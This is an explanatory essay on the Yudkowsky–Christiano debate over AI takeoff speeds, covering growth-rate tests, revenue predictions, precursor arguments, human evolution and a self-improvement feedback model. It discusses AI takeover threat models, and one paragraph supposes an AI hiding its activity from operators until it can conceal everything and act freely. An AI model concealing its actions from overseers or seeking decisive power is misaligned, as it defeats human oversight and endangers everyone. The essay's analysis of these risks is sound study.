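# Useful AI before takeoff as a test of discontinuity views

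## What is the dispute between gradualist and discontinuity views of AI?

"Takeoff" is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, describes it similarly. Writers on both sides of the dispute mostly agree that takeoff will happen, but they disagree about what the world will be like shortly before the most powerful AI exists.

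Gradualists expect weaker AI to change the economy greatly before very powerful AI arrives. Proponents of the discontinuity view expect AI's power and effects to jump suddenly once it passes a threshold, and think life may look fairly ordinary until then. Older texts call the gradualist picture "slow takeoff" and the jump "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" or "FOOM".

The trigger for the jump is usually the arrival of AI that can drive its own improvement. While humans do the research, AI improves about as fast as people can think of ideas and test them. Once AI does the research itself, each improved system is also a better researcher, so the next improvement comes sooner or takes less effort. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

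*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known defender of the discontinuity view. For decades, human engineers doubled the density of transistors on computer chips about every year and a half. Designers who thought a million times faster would do a year of thinking in thirty-one seconds, and dividing the doubling time by a million gives less than a minute. The essay grants that factories and materials would limit progress long before it reached that speed, but the old pace depended on human minds and might not continue once faster ones did the design.

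### From the 2008 debate to "Takeoff speeds"

The dispute took its modern form in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts, which centre on whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. According to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two men debated the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

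Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution. Many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades, each one a step towards others, and no single moment would mark the change. Yudkowsky expected the decisive period to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Part of Hanson's case now looks weaker, because he thought the first human-level AIs would be uploads, meaning software copies of human brains, and machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading.

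Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), restated the gradualist case without the uploads in *Takeoff speeds*, a post on his blog, The Sideways View (Christiano, 2018). The post is about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though authors differ on the exact threshold. Christiano contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely.

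Christiano concludes that a slow takeoff means a larger effect on the world, sooner, because very powerful AI comes before incredibly powerful AI and makes the world strange early. He places the main disagreement in the period before superintelligent AI exists. His word "slow" has misled many readers into thinking he expected AI to matter less or arrive later. Yudkowsky went through these passages line by line in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, which the two published as a transcript.

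### Christiano's test

Christiano also offered a test, by which a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output, or gross world product, is the total value of the goods and services that the world produces in a year. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

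The word "complete" matters because if output doubles in one year, it will normally also have doubled over the four years ending with that year. So the four-year interval has to be over before the one-year interval starts.

Output that doubles in T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which turns the test into growth rates:

| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3.1% |
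| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The top row roughly matches present growth. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Christiano's four-year doubling therefore requires growth at about six times the present rate for four years.

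World output has not come close to doubling in four years in modern history. Tom Davidson, who built a detailed economic model of takeoff, notes in his *Takeoff speeds report* that world growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and that the five-year average last did so in 1974. He also finds that the time world output took to double shrank by a factor of two to three with each doubling between 1100 and 1913, and by less than two since then. Going from a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling would be a factor of four, and Davidson finds a plausible precedent for more than that only around the agricultural revolution. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that doubling times would shrink by a factor of about two each time. Davidson expects a couple of reductions by a factor of three or four, and gives more than a 20% chance to one larger than eight.

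The test is stricter than it looks. Suppose growth runs at 3% for three years, then reaches 30% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. Output rises only about 42% over the first four years, short of the doubling required, so this counts as a fast takeoff even though the world economy grew faster in the fourth year than in any living person's lifetime. Passing would require roughly three years of growth at 30%, or four at 19%.

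A slow takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares it to the face of Everest, which is continuous at every point but still steep. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the field much of its vocabulary, used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days, according to AI Impacts. A four-year doubling followed closely by a one-year doubling would be moderate on that scale. Bostrom was also timing the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, whereas Christiano was concerned with what comes earlier, so two people can both say "fast takeoff" and mean different periods.

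### What Christiano attributed to the other side

The 2018 essay also describes the opposing view, and much of the later argument goes back to that description. In a fast takeoff, Christiano wrote, weaker AI systems may have significant effects, but these are "nothing compared to" those of the real AGI. Whoever builds that AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Growth goes from 3% a year to 3000% without stopping at 30%.

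A growth rate of 3000% means that output multiplies by 31 in a year, or doubles about every ten and a half weeks. The figure was presumably meant as a sketch, and Yudkowsky, for one, rejected it as a description of what he expects. Since it is an opponent's summary, it should carry less weight than the other side's own writing.

It also allows for more than later readers tend to notice. Weak systems "may have significant impacts", and Christiano set no dollar limit on those impacts. His only figure for the period before the jump is growth of 3% a year, and a world growing at that rate can have a large and profitable AI industry.

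Christiano favored the gradualist view but was not certain of it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, so he did not think events were bound to prove the discontinuity view wrong.

People in AI safety care about the answer because it changes what they should do now. If takeoff is gradual, the essay argues, everyone will see it coming. Researchers can study systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments will have time to react, although the outcome will depend on many competing companies and states. If there is a jump, it may come while most people still think transformative AI is thirty years away. Researchers would have to develop methods for controlling such a system beforehand, without trial and error, and the first group to build one might determine the outcome.

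### Four things that "economic impact" can mean

Christiano's test concerns total output. Much of the argument since then has concerned other quantities, and people slide between them easily.

Usefulness to users is the loosest standard. A student who gets a good explanation of a proof from a free chatbot has benefited, even if the benefit never appears in any company's accounts. A system can also be very useful to a few people without having a visible effect on the economy.

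An AI company's revenue is decent evidence that its products are useful, since people seldom keep paying for something useless. But some of that revenue only replaces other spending. When a firm cancels a translation contract and buys an AI subscription, the AI company's revenue rises, but world output may hardly change. AI companies also often quote a run rate, which is recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this can be far higher than its actual revenue over twelve months.

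Companies invest in chips, data centres and power stations in the hope of later revenue. This spending counts towards output as construction happens, whether or not the finished data centre ever proves useful. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports that the IMF credits AI investment with holding up world growth in 2026, but warns that the spending has come before any widespread improvement in productivity. Taiwan, which supplies much of the hardware, has a growth forecast of 10.7%, which shows strong demand for chips but doesn't measure how much work AI does.

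In a summary of his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson estimates that world output is about $100 trillion a year and that about half of it goes to human labour. By his rough arithmetic, AI would add about $0.5 trillion a year if it took over 1% of the cognitive work, and about $10 trillion if it took over 20%. The larger figure is one tenth of world output, which the world economy adds in about three years of ordinary growth.

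An AI industry could grow from nothing to a trillion dollars of yearly revenue in five years, one of the fastest commercial expansions ever, and add only about 0.2 percentage points to annual world growth, even if every dollar were new output. The revenue would look like strong support for the gradualist view, but the added growth would barely count toward Christiano's own test.

### Capability and impact can take off separately

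Davidson also distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how fast AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. For economic impact, he takes "significant" to mean about $5 trillion a year of added output, and "transformative" to mean a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the growth rate.

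Davidson's own estimates are mainly about capability. He estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they tried. His median is three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

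Fast capability growth makes fast impact more likely but does not guarantee it. If regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles keep AI out of most of the economy and give way only over decades, its impact will be slow even if its capabilities improve very quickly. Slow capability growth can also lead to fast impact, if more advanced systems take less time to adopt than their predecessors did. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks nearly all economic effect until an AGI with its own goals seizes power by force. World output would show nothing unusual until then, even if the AI had been improving smoothly.

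Physical inputs can also limit output. Extra thinking can't replace the materials for a house, or the person or machine that assembles them. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stay fixed. He concludes that economic measures lag behind capability, and that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

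Neither side can therefore easily use economic data as evidence for its view. AI may be capable even if it has had little visible effect on the economy. Revenue may be rising gradually only because businesses take time to change how they work, so its rise does not show that capability will keep rising gradually.

### How evidence shifts the odds

Evidence can favour one view without settling the matter. The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly it does so. This ratio is how many times more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds.

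Suppose someone starts with Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of a jump, or odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the gradualist view. AI revenue then passes some impressive figure. For illustration, say the chance of this was 90% if the gradualists are right and 60% if a jump is coming. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are 3 to 1, and the chance of a jump falls modestly, from 33% to 25%.

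If such revenue had only a 10% chance of appearing when a jump is coming, the ratio is 9, the odds against a jump become 18 to 1, and the chance of a jump drops to about 5%. If the revenue was equally likely on both views, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

The observation is the same in each case, but the cases differ in how much revenue the discontinuity view allowed for before the jump. That depends on what the view's defenders claimed and what their claims imply. They may have predicted that AI would have little economic effect before the trigger, or Christiano may have read that prediction into their claims. If they did make the prediction and it has failed, the failure may refute the discontinuity view, or it may only postpone the test until AI can drive its own improvement.

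## Did discontinuity theorists predict little economic impact before the jump?

By 2021, Yudkowsky was predicting that world output would stay on its old trend until the world ended. He also doubted that AI would earn trillions of dollars before then, though he allowed for exceptions. He did not claim that early AI would be useless. His and Bostrom's older texts are mostly about other things.

When Christiano shared "Takeoff speeds" with other alignment researchers in 2018, he added a short summary of the view he was arguing against. He believed its proponents thought something made weak AI systems "radically less useful" and pictured AGI arriving in a world that still looked much like 2018. These are separate claims, since AI can be very useful without changing how the world looks.

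### The older texts, 2008 to 2014

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a discontinuity once an AI understood AI theory well enough to work on it as human researchers do. The ability to rewrite its own code would not be enough. This prediction doesn't limit how much economic impact AI could have beforehand. A system could translate contracts or drive lorries for years without understanding how to do AI research, so the prediction is consistent with either a large AI industry or none before the jump.

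Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in posts such as *Recursive Self-Improvement*, *Total Tech Wars* and *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, and much of their argument was about whether a single project could outgrow everyone else.

In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's early writings dwelt too much on recursive self-improvement and too little on the progress that would come before it. Yudkowsky replied that he had always meant recursive self-improvement as the way AGI would go much further once it had got far enough, not as the way AI would first reach human-level generality.

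He admitted that, while busy answering Hanson, he had failed to consider that AI might advance quickly by duller means, such as making real progress on a problem by running 10,000 of Google's AI chips. He thought this showed that Hanson's case for slow progress had failed even earlier than he himself had argued, and that his own claims about self-improvement still stood.

Yudkowsky gave this account of his old position thirteen years later, in the middle of an argument, so it deserves some suspicion, but it does fit the 2008 passage. If the account is right, the old argument neither predicted nor ruled out powerful AI without self-improvement. But Yudkowsky also concedes that he hadn't pictured such AI, so a reader in 2008 could reasonably have expected less from early AI than actually arrived.

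Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about the return on thinking, not the economy. It considers how much more intelligence results from using intelligence to improve a mind. In 2021 Yudkowsky described the method as taking a historical observation, such as the evolution of humans, and asking what lower bound it puts on that return. In the paper he also warns readers not to confuse an intelligence explosion with a general speedup of the economy or technology, which he treats as a separate thesis with its own models, including Hanson's. This distinction leaves open how large the AI industry would be before the explosion, so the paper is best counted as containing no prediction on this question.

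Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closer to saying that early AI would be weak, but only conditionally. If one key insight eludes programmers for a long time, he wrote, AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level" once someone finds it. In that case, the systems built just before the insight might be of very little use. Bostrom also thought that an individual or a small group might make the last breakthrough, though this was less realistic for an AI with many parts that had to be carefully tuned to work together. He described what could happen under various assumptions without saying which he thought most likely.

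Readers have disagreed about what he and Yudkowsky had in mind. In one online exchange, a reader took them both to believe that a team would find a last piece of deep mathematics, combine it with what everyone already knew, and quickly take over the world. Another reader, who had eagerly read the book when it came out, remembered the missing mathematics as an illustration of how fast things *could* go. This reader recalled a likelier story in which one project would put all its effort into AGI while others held back, and would keep its lead.

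If a crucial piece is missing until the end, all earlier AI systems may be weak. But if most of the pieces already exist and nobody has yet tried to build AGI, companies may already be selling useful products made from them.

The reader who favoured the mathematical interpretation reread two chapters of *Superintelligence* and found Bostrom frustratingly non-committal. The other reader also wanted to know what Bostrom's median expectation had been. The first reader noted that Yudkowsky had stopped talking about deep mathematics some time after 2011 and was discussing large neural networks by about 2016, but never said whether he had given up the older argument.

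For some years after 2018, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published no substantive reply to Christiano. A comment under *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a question on the forum LessWrong, explained that they still disagreed with him but had other work to do, and that their views had many parts to set out. Until 2021, people who wanted to know what this side expected of the economy had little to go on except a description by its leading critic.

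### World output

Yudkowsky was much more explicit in his comments on "Takeoff speeds", published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected growth to stay at 5% a year, rather than make Christiano's leap to 3000%, until everybody "falls over dead in 3 seconds". The 5% was not a forecast of faster growth, since he later gave the same figure from memory as the current rate, which Christiano corrected to three or four percent.

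On Christiano's test, he also said he would happily argue that no four-year doubling of world output would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. He reasoned that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but an AGI building its own molecular machinery could depart from that trend with nothing to bring it back.

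He told Ngo more plainly that he did not expect economic output to depart from previous trends before the world ended. He could even imagine AI lowering output, perhaps by 5%, if text generators became good enough to file lawsuits and environmental objections automatically.

Yudkowsky was less sure of this than the tone suggests. Soares, the moderator, guessed that Ngo was asking whether humanity would spend much time with systems that could raise world output dramatically, and how Yudkowsky could be confident that it wouldn't. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't feel confident about this sort of thing. Two months later he added a note saying that he had understated his confidence. He would be very pleasantly surprised if humanity spent five years with such systems actually being used to raise output. No single principle ruled that out, but several undramatic things would have to go differently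 from what he expected.

Christiano then proposed a milder sign, world output growing by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. One such year would fall well short of his own test. Yudkowsky thought 10% growth would be hard to reach. He wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and said 10% growth from many separate, narrow uses of AI was consistent with his model. But if it happened, he would agree that events looked much more like Christiano's story than his own.

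Yudkowsky predicted that AI would have no visible effect on total output before the jump, and he named an observation that would count against this well before the end of the world. He seems to have held the prediction fairly firmly, but he didn't treat it as something his theory required.

### Trillions of dollars in revenue

In 2021, Christiano explained what he meant by things getting crazy before takeoff. Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip manufacturing would expand massively, and soaring valuations of AI companies would channel a significant fraction of world output into AI research and hardware. The reply was that this was "pretty darn prohibited". Christiano put spending at the time at roughly $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research, and he was betting that it would reach trillions.

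Yudkowsky asked whether that money would come in hope of future profit or because profits were already in the trillions. Christiano said it would come mostly in hope of future profit, but that revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky replied that "this all" sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

The words "this all" cover research spending, chip factories, valuations and revenue together, so the remark doesn't set a precise ceiling on AI revenue. Three minutes later he qualified it by describing a way AI might make trillions after all, though this was not what he mainly expected. Chatbots could persuade hundreds of millions of susceptible people to hand over much of their income, with many regulators unable to stop it. He compared this to Bitcoin, which he said had reached a trillion dollars by holding off regulators for long enough. On this account, trillions were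 unlikely because there were too few markets where AI would be free to earn them.

Later that evening he wrote that the AI that ends the world need not have had an earlier prototype, with 90% of the same technology, that earned a trillion dollars. His view "does not mandate per se, but sure does permit" this, he wrote, and he thought it was part of the main story if AGI came soon. A trillion-dollar precursor would therefore go against his expectations without contradicting his claim.

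By the next day he had softened his position further. He wrote that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research, and the decisive prototype could still be an odd project outside the main effort. He could also imagine AGI coming from further work on an approach that had already made its early investors rich. He could imagine, a bit less easily, that it would come from the center of the investment boom. He thought everyone would die in those cases too.

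These remarks are a prediction against trillion-dollar revenue, but so heavily hedged that such revenue would count against Yudkowsky's view without refuting it. They are much less informative about smaller sums. Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars of yearly revenue "pretty seamlessly", just by redirecting research that technology companies were already paying for. So neither man treated revenue of that size as the point where their views differed.

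### Useful products

Christiano also tried to find out whether a successful AI industry would surprise Yudkowsky at all. He first suggested that it should be surprising for AI to have massive economic impact without what Yudkowsky called the core of generality, whatever lets human minds master so many things that evolution never trained them for. As an example, he asked whether it would be surprising if, ten years later, in 2031, AI was "a pretty big deal" but there was no AGI.

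Yudkowsky answered, "Mildly but not too surprising". He imagined that people would have built a lot of neat things in areas where AI can learn from playing against itself or from huge datasets. The possibilities he listed included self-driving cars, a much better coding assistant, and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry.

Christiano's question shifted from "massive economic impacts" to "a pretty big deal", and it is not clear which phrase Yudkowsky was answering. Yudkowsky's example, a hundred-billion-dollar industry, suggests the scale he had in mind. An industry of that size would be a pretty big deal to its customers but would not visibly change a graph of world output, so his answer is consistent with his prediction that output would stay on trend.

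Yudkowsky allowed that a superhuman translator might go on sale six months before the end and make a lot of money, but his response was "SO WHAT". He also granted that whole industries sometimes earn money before the technology that completes them arrives. Christiano said that Codex, OpenAI's new system for writing code, was not yet useful, but Yudkowsky pointed out that some people seemed to think it was.

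Yudkowsky sounded unenthusiastic about the technology he expected before AGI. Ngo asked him what the most impressive technology on the market would be before AGI killed everyone, and Yudkowsky suggested anime companions that could hold impressively humanlike conversations. Ngo said he had expected something more advanced. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was arguably already more advanced in some respects, and that as far as he knew people had not done much with it. In the same conversation he wrote that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. In November he softened "expect" to something closer to a very tentative guess.

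Yudkowsky therefore allowed for useful AI and named examples of it, but he did not expect much from it. Someone who had listened only to him would probably have underestimated how much people would use AI before AGI, though they would have had no reason to think it was impossible.

### Three grounds for expecting little effect

Yudkowsky gave several reasons for expecting AI to have little effect on the economy before AGI, often without distinguishing them. They should be considered separately because they rest on conflicting assumptions about what early AI can do.

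One reason is that a precursor may contain most of a later system's technology but have almost none of its effect. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with nineteen of the twenty insights it needs would not necessarily have 95% of the later system's intelligence. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. He similarly wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was not transforming society because it was below the threshold for doing so.

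This is the only ground that implies early AI will not be very useful. Even here, Yudkowsky was partly making the weaker point that "most of the technology" does not always bring "a good part of the impact". He also warned readers not to treat the story he told as the foundation of his whole view.

The next reason is regulation. Yudkowsky argued that companies can already manufacture houses cheaply and scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but building rules and drug approval hold them back. An AI that could do the same things would run into the same obstacles. On this argument, AI could be very capable and still add little to output, because a lack of capability was never what limited growth. But he said that if he had to bet on a product whose income would suddenly jump, he would choose one like Codex, in a relatively unregulated field.

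Ngo was not convinced. He agreed that regulatory barriers are a huge problem, but thought they were nowhere near severe enough to produce a fast takeoff. In a comment a week later, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, called the argument about regulation a fair point. It moved him somewhat towards expecting less AI in use by the time dangerous AI exists, but he was not sure it changed his estimate of the danger.

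The remaining reason is that AGI may come before anyone has had time to make much use of its precursors. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the main thing his model ruled out was AI reaching a certain level and then staying there for ten years while companies perfected it, got it approved and spread it widely enough to change the trend in world output. His model did not rule out new technologies appearing in a laboratory. He said the people who build AGI could build a self-driving car if they wanted to, but might not get it onto the roads before the world ended.

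*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* makes a similar division. The essay describes AI reaching a point of no return before it has raised world output, either because nobody has yet invented the capabilities that would make output grow or because people have not used them widely enough for long enough. It adds that the capabilities that raise output may differ from those that bring the point of no return, and may take a different length of time to have their effects. Anyone who expects output growth and the point of no return to arrive together has to explain why.

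Suppose an AI company has millions of paying customers and its sales are rising quickly. This counts against the claim that precursors are weak, especially if customers pay for a wide range of work. It counts against the claim about regulation only if the customers are in heavily regulated parts of the economy. It barely counts against the claim that time will run out, since someone who expects AGI in three years can agree that the product is excellent and its sales are soaring. That person's view becomes harder to defend if the three years pass and the product keeps spreading.

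Later readers have disagreed about which of these grounds Yudkowsky relied on. In a 2023 discussion, one commenter recalled that Yudkowsky and MIRI had often stressed a fast takeoff that would take people by surprise before narrow AI had changed the world much. The commenter credited Christiano with correctly predicting that AI would change the world noticeably before AGI, and thought Yudkowsky had failed to acknowledge how far his own views had moved towards Christiano's.

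Christiano said in that discussion that he expected weak AI to have a major impact, while Yudkowsky expected it to have very little. Another commenter disagreed. As this person understood Yudkowsky, nothing very transformative might happen before AGI because there wouldn't be enough time, not because early systems would be weak. On this reading, revenue from those systems would keep growing at some rate until AGI arrived, possibly when AI was already a ten-trillion-dollar industry but probably sooner.

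The 2021 transcripts partly support both commenters. The first correctly described the world Yudkowsky expected. Shortage of time was a large part of the reason, as the second said, but not the whole reason, because the arguments about chimpanzees and the threshold for GPT-3 concern the weakness of AI before the jump. The charge that his views had shifted is harder to check, because it rests on one person's memory of what MIRI used to emphasise, and the passages from 2008 and 2013 do not contain the prediction he is supposed to have abandoned.

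A third commenter thought Yudkowsky had never claimed to be very certain how much money "weak" cognition could make and had since become less certain. The commenter thought he still believed in a deep difference between weak and strong cognition. In a comment after his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky summarized his own story as looking a lot like business as usual until the world starts to end sharply.

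## How could a sudden jump follow AI that is already useful?

A sudden jump could follow useful AI if something other than AI's usefulness triggers it. Yudkowsky suggested several possible triggers, including a feedback loop in AI research and a kind of general intelligence that earlier systems lack. Christiano replied that in each case people would have built and sold weaker versions of the same AI years earlier.

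### The argument from precursors

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly less intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make. The weaker AI would already transform the world, making growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the stronger one would. Developers want useful systems, so if general problem-solving ability helps a lot, they will build it in as early as they can, even if that makes the AI slower or more expensive.

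Christiano also argued that the pursuit of profit should produce AI that transforms the world before AI that could take it over. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have raised half as much, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors would not pass up that opportunity.

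Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a precursor but doubts that it will come early enough or do enough to matter. Physicists at the University of Chicago had a reactor that could almost sustain its own reaction only about an hour before they had the first one that could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. A precursor could come five days or five years before the jump, and Christiano's economic predictions require a gap closer to five years.

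A small difference in technology can have a large effect. Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at the board game Go, added only a little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to do nothing suspicious. If it got slightly better at concealment and could hide everything, it would be free to act, and its behaviour would change completely. It could be earning money for its owners the whole time.

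He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. This is a weak example against Christiano, whose claim is about the performance of whole industries. Online shopping as a whole could have grown smoothly even if no other company came close to Amazon.

Yudkowsky's answer on profit is stronger. He thought the argument assumed that people could easily control the most powerful AIs anyone could build. He believed an AI able to transform the world quickly despite bureaucratic resistance would be powerful enough to improve itself without limit if its operators failed to control it. Sensible owners would therefore hold it back until they could use it to prevent a disaster, and careless owners would cause one, so there might not be six months of profits in either case.

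Christiano's argument also depends on investors looking in the right places. He thinks large jumps mostly happen where few people are working, as in computer Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. He expects that by the time AI is powerful enough to matter, the industry will have invested trillions and found the easy gains.

One participant in the later discussion split this into two predictions: a quantity that many people are working hard to improve will rise fairly continuously, and people will be working hard on the abilities that make AI powerful. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the second. Someone might spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, because hardly anyone knew it was crucial. Christiano's premise becomes easier to believe as spending on AI grows, though a large total doesn't show that the money is going to the abilities that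 matter most.

### Humans and chimpanzees

According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, people who expect a jump usually cite human evolution. Our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees. Within a geologically short time, their descendants had language, art and science and dominated the planet. If a small biological change could have such a large effect, a small change to an AI might too.

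Christiano answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution selected them for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. Traits under direct selection change gradually, but other traits can change very quickly as a side effect. A defender of this answer added that humans outperform chimpanzees by much less at the tasks evolution shaped chimpanzees to do. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so Christiano expects it to rise gradually and an AI at the chimpanzee stage to be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

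A comment under *Continuing the takeoffs debate* makes the same argument about culture. Culture is very useful, but it gives an animal little immediate reproductive advantage, so natural selection did little to favour the abilities behind it. Developers who keep the most useful AIs would favour such abilities early, even if their search methods were no better than evolution's.

Christiano also put an upper limit on how much the human case should change anyone's mind. Suppose intelligence improves smoothly when someone is aiming for it, and let p be the chance that evolution, which was selecting for something else, would still have produced a sudden jump to humans. Even if the opposing view made the jump certain, the likelihood ratio in its favour would be only 1/p. The human case can therefore multiply the odds of that view by at most two if p is one half, or ten if p is one tenth.

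The strength of Christiano's explanation depends largely on how plausible it was before anyone used it to account for humans. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few pieces of evidence against them often don't deserve a high prior probability.

He mainly replied that what evolution selected for matters less than what it produced. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Selection for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans produced brains that could eventually build nuclear plants. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must let it master many subjects at once, and that AI developers might come across one.

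Yudkowsky conceded that the path should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. Machine learning had already produced systems with wide but shallow competence, which evolution never did. But for Christiano's test to support Christiano's view, one of these intermediate systems would have to be general enough to double the world economy in four years, and people would have to fail to find the more general kind in the meantime. Yudkowsky thought this was an oddly specific thing to expect.

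Later in September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about the biology, joined by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI's future. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons. He extrapolated from the relation between brain size and ability among humans to put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky doubted the comparison because people with an IQ of 40 may mostly have damaged brains rather than small ones. He also asked why elephants or large dinosaurs had not become intelligent long before humans did, if adding neurons was enough.

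Shulman's partial answer was that primates may have needed only brain tissue that could gain neurons with less added mass, not a new way of thinking. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, where they seem to control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, in half the mass. Brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6 among rodents and 1.1 among primates, so ten times as many neurons would require about forty times the brain mass in a rodent but only about thirteen times in a primate. Shulman admitted that the explanation did not fully satisfy him.

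When Cotra pressed him, Yudkowsky said he thought early humans had better mental algorithms than dinosaurs, but he was much less sure that a major new algorithm separated humans from chimpanzees. He also agreed that his view of takeoff would change if brain size explained most of that difference. This makes human evolution weaker evidence that AI is missing one crucial ingredient.

The human case is still not reassuring. Humans came to dominate the planet, and if that was mostly because their brains were about three times larger, then enlarging an existing design was enough. A company might get a similarly large effect by building a bigger version of a product it already sells.

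### A threshold in self-improvement

AI could also become suddenly more powerful by improving itself. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called the multiplication factor, and the reaction dies out if it is below one and grows if it is above one. Yudkowsky pointed out that a factor of 1.001 leads to a very different output from a factor of 0.999, and thought self-improving AI could behave the same way.

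In a simple model of this, every improvement to an AI enables it to find k more. One initial improvement leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), as long as k is below 1.

| Further improvements from each one (k) | Total from one initial improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

An AI at k = 0.99 has 98% of the self-improving ability of one at k = 1.01. But one improvement leads to a total of a hundred in the first AI and to an endless series in the second. If AI development works at all like this, Christiano's slightly worse AI may exist and still have only a tiny fraction of the better AI's effect.

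The number k measures how much an AI contributes to its own improvement, not how useful it is to customers. An AI could translate contracts, answer customers' questions and do half of the world's bookkeeping and still have a k of 0.5 if it were poor at finding new ideas in AI research. Revenue could then grow from a billion dollars to a trillion without k changing. Another AI might have a k above 1 but be too narrow or unreliable for anyone to buy.

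In practice, usefulness and k probably rise together to some extent, because AI research needs skills that customers also pay for. An AI that writes software well will find buyers and also help its developers build the next version. Sales of coding tools are therefore better evidence about k than sales of AI companions, though neither measures it.

How sudden the jump is depends on how long each round of improvement takes. At k = 1.001, the number of improvements per round doubles every 693 rounds. That is less than twelve hours if each round takes a minute, and nearly 58 years if each takes a month. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect short rounds. An AI could read its own code, copy itself and test changes on the copies, and extra computer chips could make it larger or run it faster. But an AI that has to train a new model or order new chips at every step would have much longer rounds.

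k also doesn't have to stay above 1. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that improvements will probably take more and more effort as AI gets better, so the feedback loop might converge. In the simple model, k would rise past 1 while easy improvements remained and fall again once the AI had used them up. One gradualist in the debate thought that k would exceed 1 well before takeoff, so passing 1 would not mark anything special.

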